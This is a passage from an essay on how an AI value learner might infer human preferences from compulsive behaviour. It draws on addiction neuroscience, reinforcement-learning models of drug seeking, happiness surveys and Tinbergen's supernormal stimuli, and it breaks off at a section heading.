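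Their main example comes from a cafeteria where people tend to take whichever is at the front, cake or fruit. Suppose a customer had perfect reasoning and willpower. He might still feel like having cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is, because how appealing food seems depends on how it is displayed. He would be making no mistake of logic, fact or self-control, so correcting his errors wouldn't produce a single preference that holds in both layouts.

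If Mara is like this customer, the learner can't find out what she "really" prefers by imagining her without her biases. A procedure of the kind Christiano proposes would give an answer that partly reflects the conditions the designer chose. The argument shows only that a stable answer isn't guaranteed, so one may still exist. A designer could ask for Mara's considered view at home and at work, before and after payday, and with differently worded questions. If she always says she wants to stop, the learner has a stable answer to act on, whether or not there is a rational agent inside her.

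In a 2009 article, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without assuming an inner agent. Their method considers the conditions under which each choice is made, such as the time of day or the order of the options. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the conditions. If her choices vary with the conditions, the method doesn't rank the options unless the economist has independent evidence that some of the choices rest on a misunderstanding and can discard them.

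Applied strictly, this method gives no verdict on Mara, because she gambles on some evenings and stays in on others. Discarding the evenings when an advertisement put her into a hot state doesn't help, because she also gambled on 5 of the 15 cold evenings. A designer could relax "never" to "rarely", but would then have to choose a threshold. The method's caution suits a learner better than its lack of a verdict does, because a learner that lives with Mara has to do something at nine o'clock, even if it only leaves the site unchanged.

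### Disowned desires as real preferences

Some writers on value learning reject the standard more directly and say that a value someone disowns is still one of their values. On this view, Bob the smoker prefers smoking, and he also believes that he prefers not smoking. The two conflict only if we assume that people's beliefs about their preferences are correct. Calling the craving unendorsed then lets Bob disown a part of himself that he doesn't like.

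This view has some merit. People disown many desires that they would do better to accept, such as a wish for rest in someone who admires only hard work. And watching Bob for longer wouldn't settle whether the craving is part of his true values, because his behavior fits either view.

A learner doesn't have to decide which of Bob's desires is genuine. Frankfurt thought that both desires belong to the addict, and asked which one the addict sides with. Bob's belief that he shouldn't smoke affects what would help him, because a gift of cigarettes would please a contented smoker but dismay someone trying to quit. The learner can record that Bob's craving is real and that he opposes it, and offer him help in quitting because he asks for it. It still needs a reason to respect requests like his, and that reason is a moral judgment about how to treat him, not a discovery about which desire is genuine.

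### Endorsing pleasure

Reflective endorsement restricts which desires count, but those desires can be for anything. Frankfurt says that a person can form second-order volitions on any basis. Watson distinguishes values from other desires by their source, not their objects. Someone could think calmly for years, imagine every alternative vividly and decide that pleasure is the only thing she wants from life. A learner using this standard would have to accept pleasure as her true preference, and if everyone reached the same conclusion, it would infer that people want only pleasure.

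The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and his second-order volition supports his drug use. If he had reflected on it carefully enough, the standard of reflective endorsement would count the drug as his true preference. That still wouldn't make him a hedonist, because he might value the drug for visions he believes are true, or because it keeps him close to his friends.

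## Wanting without liking: what drives compulsive use

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his drug, but many addicts work hard for drugs that they rate fairly low. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) explains this by separating liking from wanting, which usually go together. Liking is the pleasure of getting a reward. Wanting is the pull toward it, often set off by a cue such as the smell of a bar or a betting logo. This pull is different from a considered wish, so Mara can feel it toward an evening of gambling that she has decided against. It can even guide what a person does without her noticing it.

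### Rats that liked sugar but wouldn't eat

In the 1980s Robinson and Berridge believed, like most neuroscientists, that dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, produces pleasure. If so, rats should enjoy sugar less when a drug blocks their dopamine. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do, so researchers can see how much they enjoy a taste. The drugs didn't reduce the lip-licking. Researchers then destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in brain regions involved in reward. These rats never ate, drank or pursued anything on their own, but they licked their lips as other rats do when someone put a sugar solution into their mouths. They could also still learn to dislike the taste and would then gape at it, which showed that the lip-licking wasn't just a leftover reflex.

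Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells. Patients still rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even if they are too apathetic to get them.

Raising dopamine increases pursuit, again without changing pleasure. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), a blog post that reviews this research, describes mice with raised dopamine that worked harder for sweet food and resisted distractions better, but showed no more pleasure when they got it.

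The post also describes an experiment on rats, which normally gape at water saltier than the sea but lick their lips at it when their bodies are short of salt. These rats had never been short of salt, so strong salt had never been pleasant for them. When researchers deprived them of salt, brain activity associated with wanting appeared at the first encounter, so the wanting can't have come from remembering past pleasure. But rats short of salt do enjoy it, so they still wanted something they would like.

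In another experiment, rats came to want a rod that only hurt them. Rats normally avoid such a rod after it gives them a mild shock once or twice. But when researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region that can drive the wanting system, each time a rat came across the rod, the rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that intense wanting can occur without any liking for its target, though they suggest that this happens in only a few extreme cases of human addiction.

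Stimulating a rat's amygdala is very different from showing Mara an advertisement. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is, and that when the two diverge, the cause is often artificial interference with dopamine. Cocaine does interfere with dopamine, so this objection matters more for cake and gambling than for drugs.

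Researchers also disagree about how dopamine affects wanting. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments in which changing dopamine didn't alter which food animals preferred when food was free, but did alter how hard they would work for their preferred food. On this reading, dopamine makes an animal more willing to work for food without making the food more attractive. Neither reading equates dopamine with pleasure.

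### How drug cues gain pull

In Becker and Murphy's model, addicts develop tolerance, but some effects of drugs grow stronger with repeated use, which researchers call sensitization. In 1993 Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated, intermittent use of addictive drugs sensitizes the dopamine system of vulnerable people. Because this system produces wanting and not liking, the drug and its cues trigger stronger wanting while the pleasure stays level or falls. The change can last for years after someone stops using, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal ends.

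The extra pull comes in bursts, much like the hot states in Bernheim and Rangel's model. It also depends on context. Flight attendants who smoke typically start craving a cigarette only near the end of a long flight, when they will soon be able to have one.

Even someone who nearly always resists is likely to relapse if she faces enough bursts of craving. If she has three a day and a 95% chance of resisting each one, her chance of getting through a 30-day month without relapsing is about 1%. An AI that recorded only whether she relapsed each month would miss that she resisted about 95% of the time.

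The theory is meant to explain only some people's drug use. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4% of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem. Others may take drugs because they enjoy them or want to fit in, and may be able to stop when they choose.

### A value that learning can't correct

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, showed that a drug's pull could also grow through ordinary learning, without any sensitization. He started from a standard model in which an animal keeps an estimate, V, of the future reward it can expect from each situation. Whenever things turn out better or worse than expected, it corrects the estimate. The size of the surprise is the reward prediction error, δ. When the animal moves from situation k to situation l and receives a reward R there, the error and the correction are:

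δ = γ^d × (R(l) + V(l)) − V(k)

V(k) ← V(k) + η × δ

Here γ^d discounts the reward for the delay d, and the learning rate η sets how far each surprise moves the estimate. Once V(k) predicts the reward correctly, δ is zero and learning stops. Dopamine cells seem to signal δ. They fire when an unexpected reward arrives, but after the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead.

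Cocaine raises dopamine directly, however well the animal predicted it. Redish represented this as a surge, D, that learning can't cancel:

δ = max(γ^d × (R(l) + V(l)) − V(k) + D(l), D(l))

So δ never falls below D, and every use raises the estimate a little more.

Suppose a drug has a reward of 1 and a surge of 0.025, as in one of his simulations. Suppose also that there is no delay, nothing of value follows the drug, and η is 0.1. The estimate climbs from 0 to 1 in about 36 uses. It would level off there for a food with the same reward, but for the drug it keeps rising by 0.0025 per use and reaches about 3.5 after another 1,000 uses. The drug is no more rewarding than before, but the animal now chooses it over a food worth 3. A value learner that assumed these choices reflected preferences would also overvalue the drug.

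Redish stresses that δ isn't pleasure, and he considers the estimate closer to wanting than to liking. He also rejects Becker and Murphy's account, because the addict in his model eventually chooses a smaller reward over larger ones.

His model predicts that a higher price will deter experienced users less than new ones, because the drug's estimated value grows while its price stays the same. It also predicts that vouchers for staying off the drug will work best early on, and that dopamine will surge twice, once at the cue and again at the drug itself. Researchers found both surges in rats trained on cocaine.

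The model's best-known failure involves blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone later added to the light, because the light already predicts the food and δ is zero. In the model, δ is never zero with cocaine, so the animal should learn about the tone as well. *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested this prediction and found that blocking did occur with cocaine, as *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) acknowledges. The formula also implies that cocaine can never be less rewarding than expected, but *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (Marks, Kearns and colleagues, 2010) found that it can be.

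Redish himself thought it highly unlikely that the estimate grows forever, because the brain compensates for a drug's effects. He got similar results when he assumed that each use weakens the effect of dopamine by 1%, which keeps the estimate finite. Dezfouli and colleagues instead assumed that the brain measures rewards against a baseline, and that each use of cocaine raises the baseline slightly above its normal level:

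κ ← (1 − λ)κ + λN

κ is the rise in the baseline, N is its maximum and λ is how fast it grows. The formula for δ subtracts κ from the surge, so the drug's estimated value eventually stops growing and then declines. The revised model predicts blocking. It also makes other rewards count for less after long use, which fits reports that people addicted to cocaine respond less to money.

Despite these failures, *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* still describes a persistently positive prediction error as a leading hypothesis about why drug cues become so powerful.

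The model is harder to apply to Mara, because a gambling site doesn't raise dopamine chemically. *Disordered gambling* points out that the model implies only drugs can be addictive. A surprising win would give Mara a positive δ, but losses would give her negative ones, so her estimate should settle near what gambling is really worth to her. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) later treated addiction more broadly, as a malfunction of the decision-making system, which can more easily include gambling.

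### The "self-described mistake"

In controlled experiments, addicts often pursue a drug vigorously but report that it has little value to them, an inconsistency known as the "self-described mistake". Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, explain it by dividing decisions into levels. At the top level a person decides to get coffee, at the next she walks to the door, and at the bottom she moves her legs. Each level learns the value of its options from the level above. A drug adds a fixed bias, D, at each step down, so once learning has settled, and ignoring discounting:

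value of the drug at one level = value at the level above + D

In the simulation, an agent chose between food and a drug, each worth 15, but the drug brought a punishment of −10 afterward. D was 3, so if the top level values the drug at its true worth of 5, the middle level values it at 8 and the bottom level at 11. All three levels value the food equally. The agent sought the drug more often when a lower level was in control. Steeper discounting of the future made it seek the drug more often at every level. When the drug was available at once and the food one step later, the lower levels always preferred the drug.

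On this account, an addict who rates the drug low is reporting the top level's estimate while a lower level controls what she does. Both levels estimate how good the drug is, and the lower level's estimate is wrong, so this isn't quite wanting without liking.

Palod and colleagues' model builds on Keramati and Gutkin's *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013). The earlier model accounts for blocking, and it predicts that punishment deters new users but not chronic ones, which matches experiments on animals. Palod and colleagues haven't yet compared their results with data from addicts, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out deliberate, goal-directed choice.

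### What people report

The most direct evidence on stages of use comes from a study that followed drinkers for ten years. According to Robinson and Berridge, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported increasingly wanting alcohol, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that there is little evidence that liking usually declines, and say their theory requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking. Continued liking weakens the theory as a case against hedonism, because someone who still enjoys drinking may be drinking partly for the pleasure, but stable pleasure can't explain why the wanting keeps increasing.

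Craving also predicts behavior. A meta-analysis found that a one-unit increase in measures of craving and reactions to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later use or relapse.

In a laboratory experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to produce any pleasure or arousal they could report. They said both buttons gave a placebo and often insisted they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users also worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo. These doses are much lower than people normally take, so the experiments show only that a drug can influence choices without noticeable pleasure, not that it usually does.

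Some of the strongest evidence about gambling comes from Parkinson's patients. Without medication, they are less likely than other people to have behavioral addictions. But up to 45% of those who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or internet use. Others crave their dopamine medication itself and take much more than prescribed, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do.

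Gambling may also strengthen wanting because wins are unpredictable. Rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts food half the time than to one that always predicts it. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* associates wanting with the anticipation of a reward and liking with its outcome. Researchers could therefore look for Mara's wanting while the reels are spinning and her liking after they stop.

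The evidence for food is weaker. According to *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, people who score high on binge eating show more unconscious wanting for sweet, fatty foods. But the studies measured people at one point in time, so they can't show whether the wanting caused the overeating or resulted from it.

The evidence is weaker still for social media feeds. Robinson and Berridge cite brain-imaging evidence for binge eating, gambling and compulsive sex or pornography use, but none for social media. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues wasn't designed to separate how much people want to use the apps from how much they enjoy using them.

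### Relief, low mood and choice

In the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start using a drug for pleasure and continue in order to escape withdrawal. In opponent-process theory, which makes this explanation more precise, a drug's pleasant effect triggers an unpleasant one that counteracts it, and the unpleasant effect becomes stronger and lasts longer with repeated use. The addict therefore enjoys the drug less, feels worse between doses and takes more to feel normal.

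If addicts keep using a drug mainly to escape withdrawal, their behavior supports a hedonist reading, because they are trying to avoid feeling bad. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people use drugs for this reason but deny that it is the main problem in addiction. Withdrawal from cocaine can be fairly mild and short, and many people relapse when they aren't in distress.

Low mood can last much longer than withdrawal. The psychologist Lee Hogarth argued in 2020 that addiction is mainly goal-directed choice, in which people value a drug more when they feel bad. This also supports a hedonist reading, if they want the drug in order to feel better. Hogarth argues mainly against theories that treat addiction as habit or compulsion. Robinson and Berridge agree with him that addiction isn't just habit, since addicts are often ingenious about finding money and dealers.

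Some evidence does favor habit. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes an experiment in which 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 healthy volunteers learned to respond to earn points or avoid a shock. The researchers then made some of the outcomes worthless. The cocaine users were more likely to keep responding for points that no longer counted. If people take a drug out of habit in the same way, they may not be seeking pleasure or relief at the time. But the experiment tested newly learned responses in a laboratory, so it is only indirect evidence about taking cocaine.

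In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice*, the psychologist Gene Heyman argues that addicts choose what looks best each day, although over time these choices leave them worse off than if they had lived without the drug. He emphasizes that most addicts eventually stop, often without treatment. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people quit on their own by their thirties or forties, but suspect that many of these people never became strongly sensitized. Heyman's account doesn't settle whether people seek pleasure, because it concerns how they compare options, not what makes an option attractive.

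The philosopher Hanna Pickard also thinks that addicts use drugs for reasons, and she emphasizes that these reasons differ from person to person. Some people use drugs to cope with misery when they have few other ways to relieve it. For others, being an addict is part of their identity, and quitting would mean losing their sense of who they are. The first reason is hedonic, but the second needn't be, since a person can want to remain who she is even if it makes her unhappy.

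Many cravings are probably unpleasant, and people probably use the drug to end them, so a hedonist could try to account for Robinson and Berridge's theory that way too. But the cocaine users at the buttons weren't knowingly seeking relief, because they didn't know that they were choosing cocaine and reported no effect from it. The rats that kept touching the rod got a shock each time, so a hedonist would have to claim that staying away felt even worse.

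## From a reward for the drug to a preference for pleasure

Suppose a learner has settled the question of Mara's errors, rightly or wrongly, and gives gambling, sugar and scrolling a positive reward. Those rewards represent how much she wants each thing, but not why. That might be enough if the learner only dealt with those three things. But it also has to estimate how much people value things it has never seen them choose, so it needs to know what the things they do choose have in common.

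The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). For instance, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. The problem would be fairly easy if people valued everything exactly in proportion to the pleasure and pain it brings. He doubts that they do, because they value fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool, which have nothing obvious in common.

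He also shows how a correct reward can mislead. Miriam gets a flu shot because she wants to avoid the flu, but the learner infers that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. A utility function can record that she values both the vaccination and her health, but not that she values the vaccination because it protects her health.

### Features and weights

Designers often let a learner generalize by describing every option with a short list of features. The learner then estimates a weight for each feature and adds up the results. With two features, the reward would be:

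R = w₁ × pleasure + w₂ × other people's good

Once the learner has the weights, it can put a value on a drug that nobody has tried, provided it can predict the drug's features. But the weights depend on which choices it learned from. Here is a small invented data set, showing how the option Mara chose differed from the one she turned down:

| Choice | Difference in pleasure | Difference in other people's good |
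|---|---|---|
| Gambling over a quiet evening | +1 | 0 |
| Cake over an apple | +2 | 0 |
| Scrolling over tidying up | +1 | 0 |

If Mara is noisily rational and α is 1, the odds of each choice are exp(w₁ × difference in pleasure + w₂ × difference in good). The difference in good is zero in every row, so the learner would predict the same choices whether it set w₂ to 5, 0 or −5. The data therefore provide no evidence about w₂, and more rows like these wouldn't help.

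The prior therefore determines the learner's estimate of w₂. A designer who prefers simple reward functions will usually choose a prior that keeps a weight at zero unless there is evidence for another value. The learner then infers that w₁ is positive and w₂ is zero, meaning that Mara wants only pleasure, although it has never observed her making a choice that affected anyone else. A learner might instead keep a wide range of values for w₂, centered on zero. But if it acts on the mean of its posterior, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, it will still behave as if other people's good didn't matter to her.

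The learner also attributes Mara's choices to pleasure partly because the designer listed pleasure as a feature. Gambling, cake and scrolling all start within seconds and take little effort. If the designer had listed "starts immediately" instead, with the same scores, the learner would have concluded that Mara mainly wants things that start immediately. If the designer had listed both, the learner could have estimated only the sum of their weights.

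### A parent who stays at home

Now add a parent who gives up a pleasant evening out to look after a sick child. Staying in is 2 units less pleasant for her but does 3 units more good for someone else. If she chooses correctly, then:

−2w₁ + 3w₂ > 0, so w₂ > ⅔ × w₁

With w₁ at 1, w₂ must be more than about 0.67, so it can't be zero. Other choices can give an upper limit on w₂. If the same parent won't cancel a holiday to help a neighbor move house (pleasure −4, good +3), w₂ must be less than about 1.33.

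These limits are less strict if the parent makes random errors. A parent who cared only about pleasure (w₁ = 1) would still stay in by mistake about 12% of the time, but the chance of her doing so ten evenings in a row is less than one in a billion.

So the learner needs choices in which pleasure conflicts with other people's good, and logs from casinos, snack shops and social media feeds contain very few of these.

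### The case for pleasure alone

A hedonist has a good answer to the parent. Pleasure goes with most of what people choose, including most of their kind acts, so it could plausibly be what all their choices have in common. It is also a single feature, and we usually prefer a theory with one weight to a theory with ten if they predict about equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't choose a rationality model by simplicity, but here the designer has already chosen one, so simplicity can help us choose between theories of what people want.

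People's reasons also often seem to end in pleasure or pain. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage from Hume to show that people hold some values for the sake of others. In it, a man says he exercises to stay healthy, and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. A hedonist would add that every such chain of reasons ends in pleasure or pain.

The hedonist would say that we scored the parent's evening wrongly, because going out would have made her feel guilty. If the guilt counts as 3 units of pain, staying in is 1 unit *more* pleasant than going out, and w₂ can go back to zero. The hedonist can treat stated preferences the same way. Most people say they would refuse Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives maximal pleasure for life, but one commenter on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* suggests they refuse because some pleasures depend on being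 real.

### Butler's reply

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, answered this kind of argument in sermons he published in 1726. He argued that the pleasure of getting something usually depends on already wanting it. Food pleases a hungry man because he has an appetite for it, and revenge would give no pleasure to someone who bore no grudge. By the same reasoning, the parent would feel no guilt if she didn't care about the child, so her guilt is a sign that she does.

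The hedonist can reply that the parent may have come to care about other people because kindness has brought her pleasure since childhood and neglect has brought her pain. She would then want the child's good, as Butler says, but only as a means, the way Miriam wants the vaccination. Butler's argument also doesn't cover pleasures that need no earlier desire, such as a newborn's pleasure in a sweet taste. So he hasn't refuted hedonism, but he has shown that pointing to guilt isn't enough to defend it.

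Another objection is that appealing to guilt makes hedonism untestable. If the hedonist can see what the parent chose before deciding how much guilt to attribute to her, no choice could count against the theory. Hedonism would then resemble Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation that people want whatever they do. It would also no longer be simple, since each new sacrifice would need its own amount of guilt.

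The hedonist could avoid this by adopting a rule, for example that a person's guilt is always g times the good she fails to do. But the rule makes the theory mathematically the same as its rival:

w₁ × (pleasure + g × good) = w₁ × pleasure + (w₁ × g) × good

The right-hand side is the two-feature reward function with w₂ equal to w₁ × g. As long as guilt follows the rule, the two theories predict the same choices, and neither is simpler.

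To separate them, we need a case where the guilt disappears but the harm doesn't. Suppose a friend offers the parent a drink that will make her forget about the sick child until she gets home. If she only wants to avoid guilt, she should accept. Most parents would surely refuse. The hedonist can say that accepting would make her feel guilty for the minute before she drank it, but then a minute of guilt has to outweigh an evening of pleasure. A strong enough present bias could produce that result, so even this case isn't decisive, but it makes the hedonist's explanation less plausible.

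The difference affects what a learner would do. If the parent stays in only to avoid guilt, the learner could help her by supplying the drink, but if she cares about the child, it should find a good babysitter.

### Choosing the less happy option

One way to make hedonism testable is to measure expected pleasure separately from choice. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, came close to doing this. They surveyed 2,699 Americans: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative telephone sample, and students at Cornell University. The surveys used 13 imaginary choices. One was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that allowed only 6. For each choice, the researchers asked which option people would take and which would make them happier. (Some people answered only one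 of the two questions, as a check.)

The two answers agreed 83% of the time. The table shows how the students' answers disagreed in four of the scenarios, leaving out students who expected to be equally happy either way:

| Options | Happier with the first, chose the second | Happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
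| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

If people wanted only happiness and sometimes made random mistakes, the two columns should be similar, as they are for the fruit. In the other rows, any errors were mostly in one direction. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favored it more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

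The study also contains the best evidence for the hedonist's view. The students rated each option on 11 things besides happiness, such as their family's happiness, their social status and their sense of purpose. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding the other 11 raised this only to 41%. In the combined model, happiness had a weight of 0.46, and the next largest weight was 0.12, for a sense of purpose.

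However, Benjamin and colleagues think the weight on happiness is probably too high, for the same reason that pleasure was given all the credit in Mara's data. If something the survey didn't measure makes an option more attractive and also makes people happier, the model attributes all of that attraction to happiness. Happiness also isn't quite the same as pleasure. How happy the Denver patients expected to feel in a typical week is closer to pleasure than expected life satisfaction is, but it predicted their choices less well. Choices disagreed with it 17% of the time, compared with 11% for life satisfaction.

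There are also reasons to discount the disagreements. The choices were imaginary, and people who answer two similar questions may think they should give different answers. When different people answered each question, the average gap between the shares favoring an option fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

A 2014 follow-up studied a real decision. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, the team surveyed students at 23 American medical schools who had just ranked the hospital training programs they hoped to join. Their rankings matched their expected happiness and life satisfaction about 70% to 80% of the time. Some students favored prestige or a place their spouse preferred.

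### Are the gaps just mistakes?

Perhaps people choose the wrong job because they are bad at predicting what will make them happy. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026), in *Is Money Overrated?*, found large prediction errors in a survey of about 2,800 Americans. On average, people expected a 20% rise in their income to raise their life satisfaction by 6.8 points out of 100. Research suggests the increase is about 1 point. The researchers showed this evidence to a randomly chosen group, who then expected an increase of 4.2 points, compared with 7.0 in the control group. Those who saw the evidence also became slightly less willing to take a job with 20% more pay and 20% more hours.

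So a learner that saw someone take the better-paid job might conclude that she values money for its own sake when she actually expected it to make her more satisfied. This helps the hedonist explain some choices, but not those of the students in the table, who chose the better-paid job even though they said it would make them less happy. The hedonist would have to say that they knew what would make them happy and failed to act on it. That could be true of some of them, but a learner would need evidence for it, just as it needs evidence before calling Mara's gambling a mistake.

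### Putting a weight on happiness

Later surveys differ on how much people value happiness compared with other things. *Would you choose to be happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2017) found that people in Britain and the United States trade happiness off against income, health, family, career success and education. On average they preferred happiness to all of these except health, and they preferred feeling good to being satisfied with their lives. That is fairly close to what a hedonist would predict, although someone who wanted only pleasure would care about health only for its effect on how they felt.

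Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, got a very different result using a much longer list. They asked 896 people to choose between small improvements, or between small losses, in 126 aspects of life. One choice might be between 2 more points of family happiness and 6 more points of personal happiness, on scales from 0 to 100, with everything else equal. A person who chooses family happiness values each point of it at least three times as much as a point of personal happiness. The learner in Mara's case lacked this kind of data, in which two features change at once and the size of each change varies at random.

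The researchers used 574,282 such choices to estimate how much people value a point of each aspect. A point of happiness or life satisfaction was worth about 1.6 to 2 times as much as a point of the average aspect. Family well-being, financial security and health were typically worth 5 to 20 times as much. For parents, a point of their children's health was worth 67 times as much.

Part of the difference between the two surveys may come from the questions they asked. People value an extra point of something less when they already have plenty of it, so a person could rank happiness high overall and still prefer a little more financial security. In the abstract of a revised version of their 2025 paper, Benjamin and colleagues report that happiness and life satisfaction are also important, but less so than family, money and health.

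The hedonist could object that parents want their children to be healthy because it makes the parents happy. The survey told people to hold everything else fixed, including their own happiness, but it's hard for parents to imagine their child getting better without imagining themselves happier. Still, on these figures, one point of a child's health would have to bring the parent more than 30 points of happiness for the objection to work.

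People may also have wanted to look like good parents. Answers about what others would be embarrassed to want explained about 15% of the variation in the estimates. But if people were mainly trying to look good, "feeling generous" and "doing your duty" would probably have scored well, and they came 107th and 103rd out of 126. The respondents were online workers making imaginary choices, and one person's point of happiness may not equal another's, so a learner shouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

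### People who don't gamble

The learner's data can also mislead it about how many people behave like Mara. Based on the Gambling Commission's figures, about 400 of every 1,000 British adults didn't gamble in the past year. Another 576 gambled but scored below 8 on the problem gambling index, and 24 scored 8 or more.

Suppose the 24 people each gamble on 20 evenings a month and the 576 on one. The 24 then account for 480 of the 1,056 gambling evenings, or about 45%. If the learner uses a gambling company's log and treats each evening as a separate observation, 2.4% of adults will look like nearly half of humanity. The 400 who didn't gamble won't appear in the log, although not gambling is a choice too, and most of them could have opened an account on their phones.

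Drug use is similar, because most people who try a drug, even heroin, don't become addicted. They have felt what the drug does but don't organize their lives around it. A learner whose data included these people would be much less likely to infer that people in general strongly prefer drugs.

These figures are weaker evidence against hedonism itself. A hedonist who looks ahead would avoid heroin because addiction is miserable, and people who gamble once a year may not enjoy it much. Some people avoid drugs only because they are illegal or expensive. Still, the figures show that a learner shouldn't take the most compulsive users as a guide to what everyone wants.

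### When a preference isn't for pleasure

Even if the learner counts compulsive use as a preference, that use is weak evidence that people mainly want pleasure. The drinkers Robinson and Berridge describe wanted alcohol more and more while their liking for it stayed stable. A reward function with pleasure as its only feature can't represent that. It needs another feature, such as how strongly the sight of a bar attracts them.

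The learner may be unable to detect this without a separate measure of pleasure. Many designers would be inclined to score gambling as very pleasant because people do so much of it. But then the learner would find that people choose what is pleasant no matter what they did, because it measured pleasure by their choices.

Suppose instead that Mara rates every evening the next morning, and she rates gambling 1 unit less pleasant than a quiet evening. If the learner still infers that she prefers gambling by 1 unit, and pleasure is the only feature, then w₁ must be −1. That would mean Mara prefers less pleasure to more, which doesn't fit her choice of cake over an apple. The more strongly the learner treats her gambling as a real preference, the more it needs a feature other than pleasure to explain it.

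If she rated gambling as more pleasant, her evenings would support hedonism, but no more than her choice of cake does. The hedonist could also say that gambling relieves an unpleasant craving, and that Mara's ratings leave this out. That may be true, since someone can forget by morning how much better she felt for an hour the night before. But to find out, the learner would have to ask her at nine o'clock, before and after she starts to play. If it assumed enough relief to make up the difference, it would do what the hedonist did with the parent's guilt.

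## Supernormal stimuli: do people want the cue or what it used to signal?

When Mara chose cake over an apple, the learner scored cake as more pleasant but didn't account for why people enjoy sweet things. For most of human history, sweetness was a sign of ripe fruit, so people who liked it got more calories when calories were scarce. The learner could therefore infer that Mara wants the sweet taste, the nourishment it used to signal, or a personal goal, such as celebrating a birthday.

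A ripe apple provides both a taste and the nourishment that the taste signals. But people can manufacture a signal without the thing it signaled, or make the signal stronger than it ever was in nature. Biologists call an artificial stimulus supernormal if it triggers a response more strongly than the natural stimulus the response evolved for.

### Tinbergen's eggs and beaks

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous. He offered nesting birds huge, bright blue plaster eggs, and the birds preferred to sit on these rather than their own. He also studied herring gull chicks, which beg for food by pecking at the red patch on their parent's yellow beak. He and his colleague Perdeck found that the chicks peck even faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip, which looks little like a gull.

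The gull research was messier than later accounts suggest. In Tinbergen's first data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He changed his account a little from paper to paper until red was the preferred color, and an abstract reproduced by Machteld (2013) raises "expectancy biases" as a possible reason. For *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated the work. According to a news report reposted in Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, the chicks again preferred black when the team used Tinbergen's design, but he had never shown them each color equally often. When ten Cate's team did so, the chicks tended to prefer red, as Tinbergen had claimed.

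Biologists also aren't sure why the striped rod works so well or what it exaggerates, even though it is the standard example of a supernormal stimulus. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the parent's beak as a crouching chick sees it. Later experiments gave this idea little support and found some evidence that the rod appeals to the chicks' inborn food preferences.

### From birds to people

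Evolutionary mismatch is the broader idea that a response which helped an animal's ancestors can harm the animal if its surroundings change faster than the species evolves. A taste for sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce. People still have that taste, but a scoop of ice cream combines more sugar, fat and salt than anything people ate then.

Sweetened food fits the comparison best of the things people use compulsively, because we know both the natural stimulus and the feature that manufacturers have exaggerated. Slot machines fit less well because they have no obvious natural counterpart. They might exaggerate the unpredictable rewards of searching for food, which would fit the way unreliable food cues attract rats, but that counterpart is a guess.

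Social media feeds have natural counterparts, such as faces, gossip and other people's approval. But the approval on a feed often comes from real people, so it isn't fake in the way a plaster egg is. Companies also tune feeds to each user, whereas Tinbergen's birds all got the same sort of egg.

The comparison is also loose for all three because people know more than birds do about what they're responding to. As far as anyone knows, a bird sitting on a plaster egg doesn't know it's plaster, whereas people know that cake isn't fruit, and many know roughly how slot machines pay out.

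### Feeding people both diets

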